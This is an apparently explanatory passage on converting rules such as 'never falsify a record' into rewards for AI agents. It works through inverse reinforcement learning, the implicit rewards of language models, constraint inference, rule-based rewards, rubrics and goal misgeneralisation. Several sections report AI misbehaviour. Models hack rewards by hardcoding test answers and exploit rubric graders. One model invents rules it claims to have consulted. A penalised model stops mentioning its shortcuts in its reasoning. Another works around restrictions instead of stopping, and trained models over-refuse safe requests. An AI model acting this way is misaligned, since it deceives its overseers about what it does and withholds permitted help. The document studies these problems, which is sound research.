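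How much remains uncertain about the reward depends on the kind of evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out this uncertainty for several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and an observer with a correct model of how the data arose.

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
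| All the optimal policies | Any change to the reward that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Shaping, and how a step's reward is divided among its possible next states |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole runs | Shaping with the same F in every starting state, the unit of reward, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |

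A noisily rational agent sometimes chooses a worse action, but it does so less often when it would lose more. Its mistakes show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect agent's choices show only which is best. Suppose the record-keeper accepts an offer of x with probability 1/(1 + e^(K − x)), where K is the penalty. With K = 11, it would accept an offer of 10 about 27% of the time, so a long run of refusals would rule out that penalty. With K = 30, it would accept the same offer about once in 500 million times. No realistic number of offers of 10 could distinguish this penalty from one of a million, even though the agent with K = 30 would almost certainly accept an offer of 100.

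Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same result in use. For most kinds of evidence, this is true when the goal is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. The penalties of 11 and one million, for example, lead to the same policy as long as nobody offers more than 10. A recovered reward may not work in a different environment.

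Richer evidence can remove almost all the ambiguity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider preferences between lotteries over runs that may start and stop in any state. If the past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures, these preferences determine the reward for every step, apart from the choice of unit. But an observer who only watches the record-keeper work doesn't have access to these preferences.

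### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption, made so far, that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward and a "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both parts, and for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Three of the reward-planner pairs that fit the honest record-keeper's policy are clearly absurd.

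- It has a reward of zero, and a planner that produces honest records whatever the reward is.
- It has the copying reward, and a planner that takes whichever action earns most at the next step.
- It has the negative of the copying reward, and a planner that takes whichever action earns least.

The last pair describes an agent that wants to falsify records and fails every time. More generally, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour there. An observer who then maximises the inferred reward can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

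Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out the absurd pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are among the simplest because they add only a few lines to it. A sensible description of a person is longer because it must also specify which of the person's acts are mistakes. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

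They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about goals or rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. A developer is in a better position to infer a trained model's reward than a person's, because the developer chose the training method and therefore the intended relation between reward and policy.

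### The implicit reward of a language model

One common training method specifies this relation exactly. Developers train a language model to earn a high reward r for its replies while staying close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a reply y, the model π maximises the average of

r(x, y) − b ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where b is a positive number that sets the cost of moving away from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution, in which Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies to x add up to 1:

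π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b)/Z(x)

Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by b gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = b ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + b ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train a model on human preferences without building a separate reward model. The formula also assigns an implicit reward to any language model, given a reference model and a value for b.

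The table shows the first term when b = 0.1.

| How much rarer the reply is than in the reference model | Implicit reward, without the prompt term |
|---|---|
| 10 times | −0.23 |
| 1,000 times | −0.69 |
| 1 million times | −1.38 |
| 1 trillion times | −2.76 |
| The reply never occurs | −∞ |

Suppose the reply falsifies the freezer log. A model that gives this reply a million times less often than before is close to following an absolute rule, but its implicit reward includes a penalty of only about 1.4 for the reply. If a developer trained a second agent to maximise this reward, with no reference model to stay close to, that agent would falsify the log for any gain above 1.4. The penalty also depends on b. It would be 13.8 with b = 1, and we can't tell from the model's replies alone which value of b is right.

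The implicit reward depends just as much on the reference model. If that model already falsified logs only once in a billion replies, and training left that rate unchanged, the first term is zero, so the reward shows no trace of the rule even though the trained model almost never breaks it. Since the prompt term is unknown, we also can't use the formula to tell whether falsifying a freezer log is worse than falsifying a patient's chart in reply to a different prompt.

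In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which calculate a score from the language model's internal representation of a reply. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from six small language models, and tested how well each ranked new replies. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated replies. The researchers attribute this to the implicit rewards' reliance on exact wording. Training can raise the implicit reward of one reply without raising it for another reply with the same meaning, and may even lower it. A low implicit reward for "I invented the reading" might therefore not extend to "I filled in a plausible value".

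Another of their experiments compares how well a model recognises a good answer with how well it produces one. The task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route than for an incorrect one in 99.3% of test cases, although the model never generated a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a reply's probability has changed, and a correct route can become many times more likely and still be extremely rare.

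Other researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human feedback. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), these methods usually treat all preference pairs alike and still face the old ambiguity that different rewards can explain the same behavior. *Learning from Failures* gives failures a special role in learning the reward and reports that this makes the reconstructed rewards sharper and more stable.

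### Inferring the rule instead

If an agent follows a rule, an observer can try to recover the rule itself. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the observer already knows the ordinary reward and wants to find the constraints that best explain why the agent doesn't just maximise it. In their model, the probability of a run is proportional to e raised to its return, and a constraint removes some runs. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible without removing any run the agent produced.

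When the laboratory has no penalty, falsifying returns 10, checking 9 and stopping 0. Under the model, an unconstrained record-keeper falsifies 73% of the time, checks 27% and almost never stops. The probability that it checks ten times in a row is about two in a million without constraints, but 99.9% if falsifying is forbidden. An observer who sees ten checks in a row therefore infers a rule against falsifying.

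The record-keeper never stopped either, so forbidding both falsifying and stopping fits even better, although the designer permits stopping. Forbidding everything the agent hasn't done always gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time until the next would improve the fit too little. A ban on stopping would raise the probability from 99.9% to 100%, which isn't enough to justify adding it.

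The first test of the method used 100 demonstrations on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. The constraints it found were all correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent would hardly ever do because the goal was in the bottom-right corner. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and marked three that were free. A rule is thus easiest to recover when the agent would gain a lot by breaking it.

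The method also needs demonstrations without violations, since a single false entry would rule out the constraint against falsifying. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) relaxes this requirement by inferring limits that the expert meets on average. Neither method can establish that the agent treats the rule as absolute. In the laboratory, a penalty of 30 explains ten honest checks almost exactly as well as a prohibition does, and the observer infers a prohibition only because the method can infer nothing else.

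Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that inferring constraints is closely related to inferring rewards. Earlier methods for complex environments solved three nested problems, searching for a cost function c, a penalty weight λ, and the policy that maximises the reward minus λc. If every positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate, λ is redundant because the search for c already covers λc. The problem then becomes ordinary reward inference with part of the reward already known.

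They compared the simpler approach with a leading three-level method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their environment. Their measures included the reward earned before the first violation and the share of runs with a violation. With a few changes to stabilise training, the simpler approach did significantly better on every summary statistic for reward and on all but one for violations. Both methods kept violations near zero even when 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's runs broke the rule. However, results varied widely between runs, and the two approaches used different learning algorithms, so the simplification may not explain the whole difference.

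Hugessen and colleagues justify the step by noting that an agent can solve a constrained problem exactly if it knows the right penalty weight. In Szepesvári's example, knowing the weight isn't enough, because at that weight the best permitted policy ties with policies that break the limit. The benchmark mostly avoids this problem by using strict boundaries rather than limits that allow some violations. The inferred cost function also gives only the relative costs of different acts, so a developer who reuses it for another task has to find a new weight.

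### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes instead of watching it work. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option, and chose the most informative pairs instead of asking about all 124,750.

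They then fitted a utility to each model's answers. Each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

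This fit is more informative than Shah's construction, which can represent any behaviour by scoring whole histories. The fit could have failed, because each outcome's single mean and variance have to account for its comparisons with many other outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, its choice from any one menu automatically has the form of a standard utility model. Evidence of a stable utility therefore has to come from consistency across menus. The approach can recover a utility that was deliberately trained into a model. The paper reports training a model to have a known attitude to risk, at two levels, and recovering both accurately from menus that the model had not seen in training.

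It is less suited to finding a rule. A model that refuses to rank human lives by nationality can't express that refusal when it has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and noted that the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly. To calculate these exchange rates, they assumed that the utility of N units of a good is a ln N + b, with a and b fitted for each good. If more of each good is better, this curve has no upper limit, so enough of one good always makes up for a loss of another, and even an absolute priority would come out as a finite exchange rate.

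Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a language model has a single utility to recover. They had seven fairly small models choose from pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. If a model has one utility with the same kind of noise for every option, and usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. All seven models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

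Failing this test doesn't quite refute the fit in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose X, Y and Z have means of 2, 0 and −1 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. A model with this utility chooses X over Y 98% of the time and Y over Z 63% of the time, but X over Z only 84% of the time, so it violates the condition despite having a single utility. A true cycle is stronger evidence, because no choice of variances can produce one. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, one of the models usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

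Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and drew one for each answer. The best-fitting number of rankings ranged from one to about five, depending on the model and the task, and a mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. If they are right, a fitted utility may be an average that matches none of the rankings behind individual answers. But some models' answers to factual questions, such as which isotope has the longer half-life, also took several rankings to fit, so the pattern need not come from competing values.

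Even a stable utility might describe only how a model answers questions about outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* were mostly abstract or unrealistic, and instead studies models' choices between real-world tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with those written for a low-ranked one.

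The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Simply urging the models to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Promises to fund harmful causes made the models' work worse, which suggests that the models did not treat the sponsor's promise as fiction.

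Preferences do predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences. Rules about what to recommend and refuse could produce the same pattern.

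## Does training on the reward teach the rule?

A reward that matches the rule exactly can still fail to teach it. During training, the agent acts and receives a number, and a learning algorithm then changes the agent so that acts with high numbers become more likely. The agent never sees the reward formula, so what it learns depends on which acts it tries and which numbers it receives.

### Penalties that never arrive

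Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which sample an act and then raise or lower its probability according to its return. Suppose each act's probability is proportional to e raised to a score that the agent learns. The average push on the score of act a is then

π(a)(G(a) − J)

where π(a) is the act's current probability, G(a) is its return and J is the policy's average return. Under the earlier laboratory reward with a penalty of 15, checking returns 9 and falsifying returns −5. A record-keeper that does each half the time averages 2, so the push on falsifying is 0.5 × (−5 − 2) = −3.5. Once it falsifies only once in 10,000 cases, the push shrinks to about −0.0014. At that rate, a training run of 6,000 attempts has a 55% chance of containing no false entry at all, and then a penalty of 15 million teaches the agent no more than a penalty of 15.

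The agent also has to break the rule to receive the penalty. This harms nobody in a simulated laboratory, but in a real one the agent commits a real violation each time it is penalised. Developers can train on examples of good behaviour instead, but then the agent learns from the examples rather than the reward.

Even when the agent does falsify a record, it receives the penalty only if the training program detects the false entry. If the program catches a fraction d of false entries, falsifying returns 10 − 15d on average, which beats stopping whenever d is below two thirds. A program that misses four false entries in ten therefore trains the agent to falsify when the sensor is broken. A larger penalty can make up for random misses, but not for a blind spot, such as entries made at night, because the agent never receives the penalty there.

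### Why "never" is hard to learn

Some rules are hard to learn even if the program detects every violation. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a learning algorithm can offer a standard guarantee for rules written in linear temporal logic, the language of "always" and "eventually" described earlier. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether the agent has followed the rule.

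| Rule | What settles it | Guarantee possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Make no false entry in the next 24 readings | The next 24 readings | Yes |
| Close the log within three hours | The next three hours | Yes |
| Never make a false entry | One false entry proves a violation, but no finite record proves compliance | No |
| Eventually close the log | A closed log proves compliance, but no finite record proves a violation | No |

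The proof uses pairs of environments that look alike for a long time. Suppose the record-keeper must run one of two maintenance commands every hour, and the rule is never to corrupt the log. In one laboratory, command A has a small probability p of safely locking the log for good, command B has the same probability of corrupting it, and otherwise the commands do nothing. In the other laboratory, the commands are swapped. An agent that always runs the safe command never breaks the rule, while one that always runs the other is certain to break it eventually. Until the log is locked or corrupted, the agent can only guess which laboratory it is in.

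After N attempts, the probability that the agent has seen either event is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 10%, the bound is 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The designer doesn't know p, so no finite number of samples is sure to be enough. The bound holds even for an algorithm with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a problem of this kind, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

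A deadline removes the difficulty. If the rule covers only the next 24 hours and p is one in a million, the wrong command breaks the rule with a probability of about 0.000024. Either command is then good enough for any ordinary tolerance, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. An "always" rule has no time limit, so the same small p can eventually matter. Rules with deadlines can be long in temporal logic, where "for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms, but other languages are more compact. For example, the logic that Makarova and Abbas use has an "until" operator with a built-in time limit.

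Yang and colleagues describe three other ways out, each of which gives something up.

- The algorithm can report how close to the best its policy is sure to be, but the answer may be that it can guarantee nothing.
- The designer can supply facts about the environment, such as the smallest probability of any transition.
- The designer can relax the rule, for example by discounting. Yang and colleagues conjecture that some relaxed rules of this type are learnable. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a false entry 100 steps from now counts for about 0.003% of one made today.

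The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, so an agent may still learn a "never" rule in practice. The difficulty also comes from not knowing what actions will do. A record-keeping agent that recognises a false entry and can always stop doesn't need to learn a hidden probability, so the result matters more for rules about consequences, such as "never cause a sample to spoil".

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

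An agent that receives plenty of accurate rewards might still learn something other than the designer's objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent's network led to it, and should not be understood as a utility function that the trained agent adopts. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A record-keeping agent of this type would leave its log unfinished if it could edit its own score instead. Turner expects that policy-gradient training will not produce agents that primarily seek reward for its own sake. If the record-keeping agent never edited its score during training, no reward strengthened a tendency to do so.

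*When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, an algorithm that plans by predicting rewards searches directly for whatever it predicts will score highest. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. Some critics consider this class too narrow to say much about modern systems, but it covers at least one important case, since OpenAI used PPO for the rule-based training described below.

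Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "optimization target", which can mean what the training algorithm increases or what the trained agent aims for. A policy-gradient algorithm is designed to increase reward, but the agent it trains may not aim for reward.

Language models often exploit flaws in their rewards, which some people take as evidence against Turner's view. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, replies that this "reward hacking" almost always means finding an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. A model can learn to do that without caring about its score. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, considers another explanation, a general tendency to bluff that also appears when models are asked about software tools that don't exist. It adds that a developer's priorities could explain both behaviors.

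If invented readings passed the checks during training, the freezer log's record-keeper has learned to invent readings, whether or not it cares about the score. Turner's argument does mean that we can't conclude an agent wants to avoid false entries just because its reward penalises them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to replace verbal arguments like this with measurement. It introduces a formal framework for calculating which training pressures make a given trait more or less common, and reports testing it on several training set-ups.

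### How OpenAI turned written rules into rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a method for turning safety rules into rewards for a chatbot.

1. The developer writes down which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each type: with a short refusal, with a sympathetic refusal, or by complying.
2. Researchers break these instructions into yes-or-no propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
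3. They rank combinations of propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above a reply with forbidden content.
4. A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a reply. The researchers tuned its instructions on 518 replies that they had labelled by hand.
5. A program chooses a weight for each feature of a reply, so that the total reward puts sample replies in the right order.
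6. During reinforcement learning, the model receives the weighted sum on top of its usual reward for helpfulness.

For a prompt p and a reply c, the total reward is

R(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where each φ is a feature, such as the probability of a proposition, and each w is its weight. The program in step 5 aims for every better reply to beat every worse one by at least 1.

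Suppose a record-keeping chatbot's reply with an invented reading scores 3 for helpfulness, and an honest reply that leaves a gap scores 1. The grader puts the probability of "invents a reading" at 0.9 for the first reply and 0.05 for the second. With a weight of −4 on that probability, the totals are 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the honest reply scores higher. But if the chatbot words its invention so smoothly that the grader's estimate drops to 0.3, the invented reply's total rises to 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is higher than the honest reply's.

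Mu and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on safety ratings from human annotators. The table shows their results, converted to failure rates. Human evaluators judged replies to 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse. For the last column, an automatic grader judged replies to only unsafe requests, taken from real conversations.

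| Training | Forbidden content, human test | Refusals of safe requests, human test | Forbidden content, unsafe requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The grader behind the last column used the same propositions as the training reward, which could make the rule-based model look better than it was. Its rate of forbidden content was slightly higher when measured with two other automatic tools, at 4.1% and 4.8%. The rules gave the best balance between the two kinds of error, but about one unsafe request in 25 still produced forbidden content, even though the rules allowed none. Training on human ratings brought the rate closer to zero by making the model refuse far more requests that it should have answered.

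The first model trained on human ratings was much worse, and refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the annotators' data on safe requests included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data. Mu and colleagues had to add bad refusals by hand before the ratings were usable. Rule-based rewards avoid this because the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal as soon as the model produces one in training. Learning by trial works well here because a needless refusal during training does no harm.

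The grader's average accuracy on the propositions rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 68%, 75% and 94% for the larger ones. Models trained with weaker graders were about as safe as those trained with stronger ones but refused more safe requests, and a designer who measured only violations would have missed those extra refusals.

It is also unclear how much of the rule the reward itself taught. OpenAI first trained its models on sample replies that followed the rules. When the researchers kept these examples but removed the rule-based reward, safety improved only moderately over the helpfulness-only model. When they kept the reward and removed the examples, the model was safe but refused more. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a post about Google's models, credits their safety to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on sample replies.

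### Rubrics

Mu and colleagues expected their method to be harder to use for tasks where quality is subjective, such as essay writing. Since 2025 researchers have extended the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that can differ for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the common practice of rewarding a model for a correct, checkable answer amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics are useful whether or not a checkable answer exists. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalise spurious steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

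A rule in a weighted rubric can be outvoted. Suppose the rubric for the freezer log gives 6 points for closing it, 5 if every reading is true and 3 for a clear note. Falsifying then earns 9 and stopping earns 8. Researchers also combine scores in other ways, and *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents with safety rubrics, describes two of them as baselines for comparison. One multiplies the reward for completing a sensitive task by 1 if the agent used only safe tools and by 0 otherwise. The other uses a separate model as a safety judge:

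R = C × g − 0.5(1 − C)

Here C is the completion reward, and g is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour safe and −1 if not. The table applies all three designs to the laboratory, where C is 1 for a closed log and 0 for an open one, and falsifying counts as unsafe.

| Design | Check | Stop | Falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rubric | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Completion multiplied by safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completion with a safety judge | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

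Only the last design reproduces the designer's ranking, and only if the judge notices the false entry. If the judge misses it, falsifying gets the same reward as checking.

It is easy to set reward values that favor the wrong answer. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adapts OpenAI's approach to a model that looks up safety rules before it answers. For a sensitive request, an answer earns 0.5 for being safe and 1.0 for complying with it. By these numbers, an unsafe answer that complies earns twice as much as a safe refusal. The researchers also found that the model sometimes made up rules and pretended to have looked them up, so they set the reward for such replies to zero.

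More detailed criteria don't stop a model from exploiting the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on one rubric, had a panel of graders from different model families assess them, and found that the models could exploit the gap between the training rubric and the evaluation. The survey also describes "criterion bleeding", in which a model satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by learning stock refusals that score well on safety but don't address what the user needs. Suggested defences include revising the rubric during training, using several rubrics at once, and treating safety as a constraint instead of one more term in the total score.

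### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also target the wrong evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what a model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to this reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

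| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by related wording | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last row gives a share of shortcuts, not of tasks. If the features in the first row track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but wrote much less about them, so anyone who judged the training by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement.

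The designer's rule was "take no shortcuts". A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and this model wrote about them less. The same would happen in the laboratory if a program searched the record-keeper's notes for sentences such as "I will fill in a plausible value", because leaving out the sentence is easier than finding the true reading. In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

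The comparison concerns only mentions, so it doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, which might have happened anyway. The case also doesn't show that penalizing the shortcuts themselves would fail, since that would be a different signal. It is weak evidence about intent, because the model may have learned to conceal its shortcuts, or training may simply have weakened a habit of writing certain words, as Turner's account would suggest. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

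The problem extends beyond Google. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by the blogger thezvi, lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among its topics. In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evaluators have to examine a model's solutions as well as its reasoning to tell whether it takes fewer shortcuts or only mentions fewer.

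## Does the converted objective give the same behaviour in new situations?

A record-keeper can follow the rule in every training case and still have a different objective from the designer's, because training tests an objective only in the situations it includes. The difference can go unnoticed until there is a distribution shift, meaning that the agent meets situations that differ from those in training.

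Suppose the designer tries two ways of converting "never falsify a record". Both rewards give 10 for closing the log. One subtracts 15 for any act on a list (inventing a reading, copying an earlier one or altering a saved one). The other subtracts 15 if the log doesn't match a reference gauge in the freezer. In training, the only way to falsify the log is to invent a number, and the invented numbers are always wrong, so the two rewards are equal. Then a software update gives the agent access to the log's clock and the gauge's calibration. The table shows the returns, assuming everything except checking takes one step.

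| Policy | Penalty for listed acts | Penalty for disagreeing with the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then close the log | 9 | 9 |
| Invent a reading | −5 | −5 |
| Shift the clock so that another hour's reading fills the gap | 10 | −5 |
| Invent a reading and recalibrate the gauge to match it | −5 | 10 |
| Shift the clock and recalibrate the gauge | 10 | 10 |

The list of forbidden actions doesn't include shifting the clock, because nobody had thought of it. A penalty based on the gauge catches that trick but fails once the agent can alter the gauge. Applying both penalties stops either trick on its own, but the agent can still evade both penalties by shifting the clock and recalibrating the gauge together.

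Examples of good behaviour leave the same gap. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a person may choose one reply over another for any of several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, so the choice doesn't determine the principle behind it.

An agent can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but often ran past it to the end of the level. Also in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The agent then followed a partner that visited them in the wrong order, even though it received negative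 rewards for doing so.

### Which rewards transfer

Researchers can test transfer directly with inverse reinforcement learning by inferring a reward in one environment and using it to train an agent in another. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some work only in the original environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) attribute this problem to reward shaping in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

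The shaped reward described earlier includes a bonus of 30 for leaving the state in which a reading is missing, so it gives 25 for falsifying and 30 for checking or stopping. Suppose an observer records these values as fixed rewards for each act, and a developer uses them in a laboratory where software rejects every false entry and asks for the reading again. The agent now collects 25 for each false entry without leaving the state, so submitting false entries forever returns 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250, while checking returns 39. Under the designer's own reward, each rejected entry incurs a penalty of 15 and does not close the log, so the same policy returns −150.

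Fu and colleagues prove that an inferred reward avoids this problem under three conditions.

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The inferred reward also depends only on the state, and gives a noisily rational agent the same policy as the true reward in the original environment.
- The original environment links all its states. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

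The inferred reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it produces the right policy for any transition probabilities. Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that only rewards that depend solely on the state can transfer to every environment. Shaping that takes the next state into account is an exception. In the laboratory that rejects false entries, this shaping would give −12 for each false entry, because the agent hasn't left the state, and every return would again be 30 higher than the original.

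The first condition is hard for rules to meet because they are usually about acts. For a penalty on falsifying readings to depend only on the state, the state must record where each reading came from. The designer can then penalise any state in which the log contains an invented reading, and the penalty transfers to new ways of inventing readings as long as the record still identifies those readings as invented. This shifts the difficulty from the reward to the record, which the agent must not be able to alter.

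To infer rewards on states, Fu and colleagues train two systems against each other. One tries to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to make this harder. The first system scores each step with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward and the terms with h absorb the shaping. The researchers then discard h and train a new agent on g alone.

The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The version with rewards on states recovered the true reward. When the transition probabilities changed, it produced optimal behaviour, while a version with rewards on actions did only slightly better than random. The researchers then used a maze and moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other. Only the agents trained with rewards on states reached the goal consistently. The others favoured the old route, which the wall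 now blocked.

In their hardest test, they inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs.

| Method | Average score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Train on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Train on the inferred reward on states | 130.3 |
| Copy the original policy directly | −58.8 |

With the inferred reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs. It scored about 41% of what it achieved with the true reward, so the inferred reward transferred only partly. Using a reward that ignores actions can also lower the score when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the version with rewards on states scored 891.9 in the original environment, while the version with rewards on actions scored 1,839.8.

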